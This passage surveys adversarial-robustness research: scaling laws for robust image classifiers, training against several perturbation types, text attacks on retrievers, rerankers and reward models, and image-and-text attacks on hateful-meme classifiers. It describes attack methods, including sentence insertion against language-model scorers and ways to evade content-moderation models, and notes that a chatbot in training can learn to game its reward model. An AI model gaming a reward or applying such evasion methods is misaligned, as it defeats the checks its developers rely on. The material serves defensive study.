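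An experiment on SVHN tested how much the missing labels mattered. With a budget of 4/255, a network trained on 73,000 labelled pictures had a robust accuracy of 75.3%. Adding 531,000 unlabelled pictures raised this to 86.0%, compared with 86.4% when the same pictures had their true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), published at about the same time, used the same source of extra pictures to improve on the best previous CIFAR-10 results.

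The supply of suitable pictures soon ran out. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that increasing the number of extra pictures from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, but increasing it to a million brought no further gain. Pictures lower in the ranking are less likely to show one of the ten categories.

### Generated images

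Generated pictures removed this limit. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Sven Gowal and colleagues trained generators on the CIFAR-10 training pictures and used their output as extra training data. The most successful generators have been diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture in small steps. Zekai Wang and colleagues used a better diffusion model in 2023, and Peng and colleagues then adjusted the network's design. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, which Wu, Song and colleagues presented in 2025, lists the results of all three groups alongside their own.

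The table shows the progress on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracies are in percent.

| Network | Extra pictures | Clean | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None | 87.3 | 45.8 | PGD |
| TRADES, 2019 | None | 84.9 | 55.4 | PGD |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7 | 62.5 | PGD |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.7 | 66.1 | AutoAttack |
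| Zekai Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.3 | 70.7 | AutoAttack |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.3 | 71.1 | AutoAttack |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.7 | 73.7 | AutoAttack |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 50 million generated | 95.8 | 75.0 | AutoAttack |

AutoAttack is a harder test than PGD, so the rise from 62.5% to 66.1% probably understates the improvement. More data does not explain all of the gain, because the networks also grew, from 36 million weights in 2019 to between 267 and 366 million in the last five rows. Results for a single design with 36 million weights help to separate the effects of data and network size. It reached 63.4% with Gowal's 100 million pictures and 67.3% with only 20 million from the better generator of 2023. The quality of the pictures evidently mattered more than their number, although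 the training settings also differed somewhat.

A generator can help a classifier even when both learned from the same 50,000 pictures. It adds no new information about the classes, but with its pictures in the mix, the classifier no longer trains on the same pictures hundreds of times, which is when robust overfitting sets in. Wu and colleagues varied the mixture of original and generated pictures used to train one network. Its accuracy against 40 steps of PGD was 56.9% with only original pictures, 73.6% with only generated pictures, and 73.8% with the best mixture, nine generated pictures to one original.

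### A formula for robust loss

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this approach could go. They trained wide residual networks (WideResNets), which are common in this research, in eight sizes from 6 million to 316 million weights. They also made seven sources of generated pictures of different quality, partly by stopping one diffusion model early to make its pictures worse. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics that a standard network extracts from generated and real pictures, with lower values being better. The sources' FIDs ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. Training sets contained from 5 million to 100 million pictures, and nearly every picture was used only once.

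From these runs they fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test pictures. Written in terms of FID, it is

$$L(N,D,F)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+F)^{\gamma}$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures and F is their FID. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23, E = 0.48, ζ = −0.28 and γ = 0.16. The first term is the loss from using too small a network, and the second is the loss from using too few pictures. The third does not shrink as the network and the training set grow. It is 0.48 for perfect pictures and 0.56 for pictures from the best generator available. The formula also predicted the losses on two sources left out of the fit, but it fitted the worst source poorly.

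Progress is slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first term takes 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes 20 times as many pictures. The computation for a training run grows with N × D, so halving both terms takes about 370 times as much.

The formula showed that the record-holding network of 2023 was too large for the number of pictures it was trained on. Using the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more pictures, and its AutoAttack accuracy was 71.6% instead of 70.7%. Their largest network had 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million pictures, counting repeats, with one original picture for every seven generated ones. It reached 73.71%, compared with the previous record of 71.07%.

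### How firm the plateau is

A straight line fitted to the results, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, converts a predicted loss L into an accuracy. For an unlimited network trained on unlimited perfect pictures, the predicted loss is 0.48, which gives an accuracy of just under 90%. With unlimited pictures from the study's best generator instead, the predicted accuracy is about 84%.

They estimated that reaching human performance, about 90% by their estimate, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with perfect images. That is about 700 million times the computation used for their best network, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. The published constants give an accuracy of about 89% at that point, slightly below the human figure.

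These numbers are much less certain than the improvement to 73.71%, which AutoAttack measured directly. The largest run behind the fit used billions of times less computation than 10³⁰ operations. Any formula with a constant third term must also level off, and the data determine only where. Their simpler fit, which has no such term, predicts a loss of 0.50, or about 88% accuracy, for 10²⁵ operations on one of the better sources of pictures. The main formula predicts 0.61, or about 80%. A third formula, which describes picture quality differently, puts the final loss for perfect pictures at 0.52, which lowers the plateau from 90% to 87%.

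The constants also describe only one family of networks, one dataset and one training method. A better method would change them, and the researchers conclude that progress will need more efficient training and better network designs.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A plateau below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some attacked pictures no longer have a correct label. To investigate, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

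On average, the people identified about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, roughly a quarter below their score on the clean versions. If they would also have identified the 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. The claim that about a tenth of attacked pictures no longer fit their labels comes from the remaining 9.54% average error rate.

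The team also applied a stricter rule to individual pictures. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, including a horse that had come to look like a dog, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest had become too unclear to identify.

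Three colleagues are enough to show that such pictures exist. When several people who know the categories and have unlimited time see a dog in a picture labelled "horse", it is hard to call the network's answer "dog" a mistake. But three people are too few to estimate the share of such pictures precisely. They also knew the research, and people unfamiliar with it might have done better or worse. The three colleagues misidentified more than a tenth of the clean versions, so the attack did not cause all of their errors.

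The human figure of 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness either, because nobody checked that people would get the other 7,371 pictures right, and the attack targeted the network rather than people. An attack designed to fool people might lower their score further. The match between the human score and the predicted plateau may therefore be partly coincidence.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid pictures, which no longer look like their labels after the attack, from the test. This raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. But they looked for invalid pictures only among those the network got wrong, so the correction could only raise the score. Some of the 7,371 pictures it got right may also be invalid. The list of invalid pictures would have to be remade for every network, because attacking each one produces different pictures.

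Even so, the findings weaken the case for a fixed pixel budget as a goal. A change of 8/255 can alter the correct label of a CIFAR-10 picture. This happens more often as networks improve, because fooling a robust network takes changes to the features that people also use, while a faint pattern that people ignore can fool a fragile one. To score 100%, a network would have to label some pictures in ways that people reject. Training may suffer too, since the team found that ten steps of PGD could make a training picture of a horse look partly like a dog while it kept the label "horse". Word swaps cause the same problem in text.

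People could still identify 1,902 of the pictures that the network misclassified, which is 19% of the test set. Most of the remaining error at 8/255 therefore comes from the network rather than from invalid pictures, and this budget is still useful for comparing networks whose accuracy is well below the plateau.

### Transformers and web-scale training

WideResNets had the best CIFAR-10 results until Wu and colleagues trained vision transformers, which cut a picture into small patches and learn how each relates to the others. Transformers easily overfit small datasets, and earlier adversarially trained ones had performed worse than WideResNets. With 50 million generated pictures, a transformer with 302 million weights reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean pictures.

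The team describes this as a gain of 3.9 points over the earlier record of 71.07%, but much of the gain came from longer training. The earlier record-holder was trained for 2,000 passes of 50,000 pictures each. After the same number of passes, the large transformer scored 72.17%, and a smaller one with 85 million weights scored 71.31%. The large transformer reached 74.97% only after 10,000 passes. The network from Bartoldson and colleagues, which scored 73.71%, is a fairer comparison because it was trained on about as many pictures. The large transformer beat it by 1.26 points, with fewer weights and a slightly worse generator.

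The transformers also needed a different optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. With the usual one, the smaller transformer's clean accuracy was only 75.06%. Switching a WideResNet to the new optimiser raised its robust accuracy by 0.11 points, so the optimiser alone doesn't explain the transformer's lead. Wu's team also raised the record on CIFAR-100, where having 100 categories makes the task much harder, from 42.67% to 44.07%.

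Transformers already led the RobustBench ranking for ImageNet by mid-2024. That year, Zeyu Wang and colleagues' *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* introduced AdvXL, which extends adversarial training to images collected from the web. Most of the training uses reduced inputs and a weak attack to save computation. A brief second stage uses full-size inputs and a stronger attack. Web images come with captions instead of category labels, so AdvXL uses CLIP's text encoder to turn the captions into training targets.

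The largest AdvXL network had about a billion weights and trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of 1.4 billion captioned images. Its AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet was 11.4 percentage points above the previous ℓ∞ record, a much larger gain than any recent one on CIFAR-10. The network and the dataset grew together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

### Volume or curation

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. These were standard models, without adversarial training. The attacks were also of a different kind, with no gradients and no pixel budget. They fell into six groups:

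- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- patterns of circles laid over the picture
- patterns of polygons in various colours
- objects cut out and pasted onto black or noisy backgrounds
- common faults such as blur, noise and fog
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the objects

The researchers measured the share of correctly classified pictures that a model got wrong after the change. Taken alone, a tenfold increase in training data went with a fall of 3.2 points in this attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a fall of 13.4. But larger models usually train on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data almost vanished:

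$$\text{attack success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{pictures}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{weights})$$

Data may matter more than this fit indicates. The largest collections mostly came from the web with little selection, so the fit combines the effects of greater volume and poorer quality. Bartoldson and colleagues treated quality as a separate term in fitting their adversarial training runs, and found nearly equal exponents for the number of images and the number of weights.

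The comparisons between individual models favour curation. DINOv2-G, which trained on 142 million selected pictures, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many web pictures nearly matched it. Four CLIP models with the same number of weights offer a closer comparison:

| Training data | Pictures (millions) | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 400 | 27.1% |
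| MetaCLIP, full set | 2,500 | 24.3% |
| DFN-2B, filtered for quality | 2,000 | 24.0% |
| LAION-2B and COYO-700M, combined | 2,000 | 18.5% |

Training on six times as much MetaCLIP data lowered the rate by 2.8 points. The combined set did 5.8 points better than the full MetaCLIP set, with fewer images. But the model trained on the combined set, EVA02, also differs from the others in its design and earlier training, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

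Filtering can also leave gaps in the training data. The DFN-2B model resisted colour changes well, but the heaviest circle patterns fooled it 87.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the model trained on the smaller MetaCLIP set. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

Brief training on the kind of change a model will face can help it as much as a much larger dataset. ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.2 million pictures, received three more passes of training with polygon patterns laid over half of the pictures. Its accuracy on ten easy categories under the strongest pattern rose from 26% to 87%, level with a DINOv2 model that had more than three times as many weights and was trained on over 100 times as much data. The extra training also helped with polygons of new shapes and sizes, but polygons in new colours still caused errors.

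## Training against several kinds of attack at once, 2019 to 2026

The ResNet-50 trained on polygon patterns still failed on polygons in new colours. The usual training objective covers only one set of changes, so there is no reason to expect robustness to others.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that training against one kind of attack gave little protection against another. They trained a wide CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and it kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack. When the attacker could also rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels, accuracy fell to 8.7%. A network trained only on rotations and shifts had no robustness to ℓ∞ changes.

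### Why two kinds of change can conflict

To explain this, Tramèr and Boneh returned to the made-up task of Tsipras and colleagues. In that task, an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every feature by a small amount, can reverse all 10,000 weak features but can hardly change the strong one, x₁. An ℓ1 attacker has a limit on the sum of all the changes. If that limit is 2, the attacker can turn x₁ from +1 into −1 but can do almost nothing to the weak features, because each is shifted towards the label by 0.03 on average and cancelling all these shifts takes a total change of 300.

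A classifier that uses only x₁ therefore resists the ℓ∞ attack but is always wrong under the ℓ1 attack, while one that uses only the weak features resists the ℓ1 attack but fails under the ℓ∞ attack. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this task can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same label.

Rotations and shifts cause a similar conflict if the features form a grid, like pixels. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move x₁ to any of 49 places. A classifier that ignores all 49 resists these shifts, but it then depends on the weak features, which the ℓ∞ attack reverses. Classifying photographs is far more complicated than this task, so the proofs show only that such a conflict is possible.

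### Training on the average or the worst attack

With n kinds of attack, each with its own set of allowed changes 𝒮ᵢ, a developer can minimise the average of their losses or the largest of them:

$$\text{average:}\;\; \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_i} L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big] \qquad \text{worst case:}\;\; \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i}\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_i} L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

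Suppose that three attacks on one picture produce losses of 0.4, 1.2 and 0.7. Average training uses the mean loss, 0.77, and updates the weights using all three altered pictures. Worst-case training uses the largest loss, 1.2, and updates the weights using only the picture that produced it. Now suppose that new weights would change the losses to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. They would be worse under average training, because the mean would rise to 0.83, but better under worst-case training, because the largest loss would fall to 0.9. The largest loss is the one that matters when an attacker can pick the best attack for each picture.

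Both methods have to run every attack. By the earlier count, an update takes 23 forward passes with one ten-step attack, and about 65 in worst-case training with three such attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh tried both methods on CIFAR-10 with two pairs of attacks. The ℓ1 budget was about 7.8, enough to raise nearly eight colour values from zero to full brightness. In the table, "both" is the share of pictures that a network classified correctly under both attacks, and "mean" is the average of its accuracies under the two attacks. All figures are percentages.

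| Training | ℓ∞ and ℓ1: both | ℓ∞ and ℓ1: mean | ℓ∞ and rotation: both | ℓ∞ and rotation: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4 | 44.9 | 8.7 | 40.0 |
| The other attack only | 53.1 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| Average | 59.4 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 73.0 |
| Worst case | 61.1 | 64.1 | 65.7 | 72.4 |
| Ceiling without any conflict | 66.2 | 68.6 | 71.0 | 76.8 |

The ceiling is the score a single network would get if it matched the best specialised network on each attack. Training on two attacks helps a great deal, but the network still scores about five points below that ceiling when it must classify each picture correctly under both attacks. The networks classified all their training pictures correctly, so the shortfall appears only on new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they could not learn features that resist both attacks. More training data might narrow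 the gap, as it does for a single attack.

The results were worse on MNIST, where training on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes together gave only about 50% accuracy. The network had learned brightness thresholds, as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had, and a dark pixel below the threshold has no gradient. An ℓ1 attacker can push a few pixels far past the threshold, but PGD has no gradient to follow towards it. Training therefore used only weak ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and gradient-free attacks later found the failures. PGD training had seemed to avoid gradient masking as long as researchers tested it with the norm used in training.

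### Choosing the norm at every step

Worst-case training runs each attack separately and compares the results only at the end. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the attacks into one search, called multi steepest descent (MSD), that compares them at every step:

$$\delta_p^{t+1} = \Pi_{p}\big(\delta^{t} + v_p(\delta^{t})\big)\;\;\text{for each norm } p, \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \text{the } \delta_p^{t+1} \text{ with the largest loss}$$

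Here v_p is the best small step under norm p, and Π_p is the projection for that norm's budget. The ℓ∞ step changes every pixel by the same amount, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient, and the ℓ1 step changes only the few pixels with the largest gradients. The search might take two ℓ∞ steps and then an ℓ1 step, a sequence that no single-norm attack would produce. All the candidate steps use the same gradient, so MSD needs fewer gradient calculations than three separate searches of the same length.

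The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent, with budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The last column is the union accuracy, the share of images the network classifies correctly under every attack.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
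| Average | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Worst case | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, because every picture lost to that attack is also lost to the union. It is usually lower. The network from worst-case training resisted the ℓ1 attacks on 39.4% of pictures, but other attacks fooled it on some of these, amounting to 4.5% of all pictures, so its union accuracy was 34.9%. Mean accuracy across the attacks does not show this loss. MSD beats average training by only 1.3 points on the mean of the three attacks but by 6.4 points on the union, mainly because average training's accuracy falls to 42.5% under ℓ∞, while MSD's lowest accuracy is higher.

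Worst-case training targets the union directly, yet it did worse here than average training. On MNIST it did better, with a union accuracy of 42.1% compared with 34.9%. Maini and colleagues found both methods hard to tune. On MNIST, only about 10% of the settings they tried for worst-case training gave a union accuracy above 40%, whereas about 40% of MSD runs passed 50%, and the best reached 58.4%. The ℓ1-only network in the table is another case of masked gradients, since it did reasonably well against PGD with an ℓ1 budget but failed against attacks that do not use gradients.

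### A learned distance in place of pixel norms

All of these methods require the developer to list the attacks in advance. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried instead to train against every change that people would not notice. No formula gives the difference that people see between two pictures, so they used a learned substitute called LPIPS. It passes both pictures through an image network, collects the outputs of the inner layers into a long normalised vector φ, and measures the distance between the two vectors:

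$$d(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2, \qquad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x',y)\Big]$$

The training objective is the usual one, but with a different limit, ε, on the distance between the attacked picture and the original. PGD can't simply clip a picture back inside this limit, so the attack used in training adds a penalty that grows once the distance passes ε. The network that measures distance can be the classifier being trained or a separate network such as AlexNet (an older ImageNet classifier).

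Laidlaw and colleagues tested the substitute by showing people an original picture and an altered one for a second each and asking whether they were the same. The AlexNet distance had a correlation of 0.94 with people's answers across seven kinds of attack.

They then compared perceptual training on CIFAR-10 with training on four attacks: ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, ℓ2 changes of up to 1, small image warps, and recolouring. The last column shows accuracy under their perceptual attack. All figures are percentages.

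| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warp | Recolour | Union of four | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 only | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Average of four | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| Worst of four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
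| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Perceptual training matched or beat worst-case training on the union of the four attacks, although it never used those attacks and took about a quarter of the time. The version with the larger gain, which used the AlexNet distance, lost 12 points of clean accuracy. On 100 categories of ImageNet, perceptual training reached 32.5% accuracy under the union of five attacks, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training. That comparison leaves out the strongest alternatives, average and worst-case training, because they took too much computation.

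Perceptual training did not use the four attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues call unseen, but it had already covered much of the pixel noise and warping they produce. Most such changes that people barely notice fall within the learned distance. Visible changes that leave the label intact, such as a sticker on part of the picture, fall outside it.

The perceptual attack also gives reason for caution about union figures. It cut the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network to 9.8% and that of the best ImageNet network to 2.4%, although perceptual training is meant to resist this kind of change. These networks date from 2020 and are small by later standards.

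### Attacks kept out of training

A stricter test uses attacks that the developer did not prepare for. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built such a test, ImageNet-UA, for networks trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes. It uses six other attacks: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to a picture's compressed JPEG form, fog, snow, and a striped texture known as Gabor noise. The attacker searches for the most harmful settings for each attack, such as the direction and brightness of the snowflakes.

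Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies would not be comparable. Kang and colleagues test each attack at six sizes and divide by the best accuracy that adversarial training on that same attack achieves:

$$\text{score} = 100\times\frac{\text{sum of the network's six accuracies}}{\text{sum of the six best accuracies}}$$

A score of 100 means that the network does as well as one given specialised training. An ordinary network averaged 14.0 over the six attacks. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 brightness levels raised the average to 42.3. Increasing the budget to 16 raised the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average to 37.5. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have seen improvement and missed that the network was becoming easier to fool in other ways.

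ℓ2 training did better, with a best average of 50.7. Worst-case training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes together took twice the computation and reached 50.9, so a second kind of pixel noise added almost nothing against fog or warping. Kang and colleagues also tested AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary picture edits and involves no attack. It raised one network's average from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering clean accuracy. That is well short of ℓ2 training, which took about ten points off clean accuracy for its best score.

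In a revised version of the 2019 paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues object that most developers still train and test against the same attacks. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, which describes the enlarged benchmark, introduces eighteen new attacks and reports that a range of defence strategies can improve robustness to them, so the weak results of 2019 were not a fixed limit.

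### Changes in combination

Union accuracy measures performance against an attacker who picks one kind of change for each picture, but a real attacker could rotate a picture slightly and then add noise. Tramèr and Boneh tested such mixed attacks by splitting the attacker's budget, for example by allowing half the usual rotation and half the usual noise. Their worst-case CIFAR-10 network had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose between ℓ∞ noise and rotation, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

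Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise made less difference, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. If a classifier is nearly linear around a picture, the effects of the two kinds of noise add up. For example, if the full ℓ∞ budget moves the score by 4 and the full ℓ1 budget moves it by 3, half of each moves it by 3.5, less than the full ℓ∞ budget alone. This reasoning fails for rotation, because rotation moves the pixels that the noise then changes.

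*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) extends this to sequences of changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, which an attacker can also combine with pixel noise. The attacker uses the gradient to set the size of each change within its own range, and also searches for the most damaging order. Order matters because the changes interact. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, adding 0.3 and then doubling its distance from mid-grey (0.5) gives 0.9, while doing the contrast step first gives 0.6. Six changes can be applied in 720 orders, so training separately on each is impractical, and a developer needs an attack that searches for the order.

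### Inserted text

Text attacks also differ from one another, more than image attacks under two different pixel norms do. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared text attacks on three types of model that score texts instead of labeling them: a BERT-based retriever that finds passages for a search query, a reranker based on Qwen3-0.6B that puts those passages in order, and a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B that rates a chatbot's answers. There is a clear test of whether an attack on such a model succeeds, because an irrelevant passage should not outscore a relevant one.

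Some attacks edited a bad text until it scored higher than a good one. They changed characters and words in simple ways, used gradients to choose token swaps, as in HotFlip, or took replacements from a language model. The search scored 256 versions at each step for up to 512 steps. Other attacks inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and counted as successful if the score rose at all. Others inserted the search query into an irrelevant passage.

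For training on edits, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences, the researchers added a penalty whenever an altered text x′ scored higher than the original x:

$$L_\theta + w\,\max\big(0,\; s_\theta(x')-s_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

Here s is the model's score and w sets the weight of the penalty. Another method took one PGD step on the embeddings, and a combined method applied this step to every text along with one edit, swap or insertion chosen at random. The table shows the success rate (%) of inserted sentences and the average number of steps that swaps from a language model needed to succeed.

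| Training | Insertion: retriever | Insertion: reranker | Insertion: reward model | Steps: retriever | Steps: reranker | Steps: reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.2 | 21.1 | 2.33 | 33.9 | 87.6 | 48.6 |
| Simple edits | 29.5 | 23.0 | 1.79 | 38.5 | 115 | 71.4 |
| HotFlip swaps | 30.2 | 21.8 | 2.04 | 35.2 | 111 | 76.2 |
| Embeddings (PGD) | 28.2 | 20.1 | 1.99 | 36.2 | 90.9 | 65.8 |
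| Insertions | 10.2 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 33.9 | 82.5 | 73.5 |
| Combined | 10.4 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 44.0 | 116 | 83.1 |

Training on swaps or embeddings hardly changed how often inserted-sentence attacks succeeded, and training the reranker on swaps or simple edits made them succeed slightly more often. The training objective would suggest this, because a swap replaces a token and PGD moves its embedding, so neither kind of training covers texts with inserted sentences. Training on insertions cut the success of these attacks by two-thirds or more. It also helped the reward model against swaps, but not the retriever or the reranker.

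Combined training lost little robustness to insertions and did best against the language-model swaps on all three models. Average scores on standard tests changed little, rising from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker, and falling from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model. Tamber and colleagues also used larger reward models to train chatbots. A chatbot in training can learn to give answers that score well without being good, which in effect attacks the reward model. A language model acting as judge chose the chatbots trained with the more robust reward models more often, by 46.3% to 42.6% in one comparison.

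The combined method trained on every kind of attack in the study except the language-model swaps, so those swaps are the best test of whether its protection extends to attacks it wasn't trained on. They needed 30% to 71% more steps than against the ordinary models, which shows that some protection does extend to a related attack, but they still succeeded at least 92% of the time. The researchers chose a very large search budget to bring out differences between models, so these success rates overstate the danger from an attacker with fewer attempts.

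A developer who trains on a list of attacks can therefore claim some robustness to those attacks, as measured by union accuracy. Protection against other attacks is strongest when they resemble the ones used in training. Training on pixel noise doesn't reliably protect against fog, and training on swapped words doesn't reliably protect against inserted sentences, because the changes are too different. A claim of broad robustness needs evidence from attacks, and combinations of attacks, that the developer kept out of training.

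## Attacks that change image and text together, 2020 to 2026

The attacks described so far change either an image or a text. A classifier that takes both lets an attacker change either or both. For example, a social media company may screen each photograph together with its caption, and whoever writes the post controls both.

### Fusion and matching

Fusion models, one of the two main ways to combine images and text, merge them inside one network. In late fusion, separate encoders process the image and the text, and the network averages their outputs before classifying them. Mid fusion joins the outputs end to end instead. Early fusion feeds image features and words into a single transformer, which can relate each word to each part of the image.

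A matching model keeps the two apart. CLIP has an image encoder E_I and a text encoder E_T, and it compares an image with a caption only through the cosine similarity of their embeddings. This is enough to classify images. The developer writes one caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the caption closest to the picture:

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(E_I(x),E_T(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(E_I(x),E_T(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

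Here tₖ is the caption for category k and τ is a temperature. The method is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training pictures of the categories. Suppose a picture's similarity is 0.27 to the dog caption, 0.24 to the cat caption and 0.15 to the car caption. With τ = 0.01, the model gives "dog" a probability of about 95%. An attacker who lowers the similarity to the dog caption by 0.02 and raises the similarity to the cat caption by 0.02 changes the answer to "cat".

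In zero-shot classification, the attacker usually controls only the image, because the developer writes the captions. In retrieval, the model searches a collection for the caption that fits an image or the image that fits a caption, and outsiders may have supplied both the images and the captions.

### Hateful memes

In the Facebook AI study *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (2020), Evtimov, Howes and colleagues attacked six fusion models that decide whether a meme is hateful. The task depends on both image and text, because the same words can be hateful over one picture and harmless over another. It is also hard. Even without an attack, the models did only moderately better than guessing between two labels.

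| Model | Fusion | Image features | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion | Late | Retrained | 59.8% |
| ConcatBERT | Mid | Retrained | 58.8% |
| MMBT Grid | Early | Retrained | 62.2% |
| MMBT Region | Early | Public object detector | 63.2% |
| Visual BERT | Early | Public object detector | 59.9% |
| Visual BERT, pretrained on images and text | Early | Public object detector | 59.3% |

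Real attackers often know more than a pure black-box attacker but less than a white-box one. Some have the training data, which companies may publish for research, and can use it to train a substitute model to attack. Others have the public object detector that some of the models use unchanged. They can alter a hateful meme's picture until the detector's output resembles its output for a harmless picture paired with the same words.

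The table shows the share of correctly classified memes that the models got wrong after the attack. The image attacks used PGD, and the text attacks used typos, emojis, split words and unusual characters.

| What the attacker has | Image attack | Text attack |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 98% (retrained features) | 25–30% |
| The training data | 44% | 16–19% |
| The object detector | 45% | Not applicable |
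| Public image classifiers only | 12–17% | Not applicable |
| Nothing, so random changes | 5–8% | 9–15% |

The image attack succeeded only 24% of the time when the attacker had full access to the models that use the object detector, less often than with access to the detector alone. The detector selects image regions in a step with no usable gradient, which the attacker had to work around. Evtimov and colleagues rightly treat the 24% as a lower bound.

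Altering the image did more harm than altering the text, even though the models depended heavily on text. The two attacks had unequal limits, since the image attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, about three times the common limit of 8/255 if values run from 0 to 1. But a higher limit on text changes might not have made the text attack as harmful, because scrambling the text until it was unreadable changed at most 30% of the answers.

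Attacking both the image and the text was most effective. An attacker with access only to the training data made ConcatBERT misclassify 73% of the memes it had classified correctly, and MMBT Grid 67%. ConcatBERT classified about 16% of all memes correctly both before and after the attack, and MMBT Grid about 21%.

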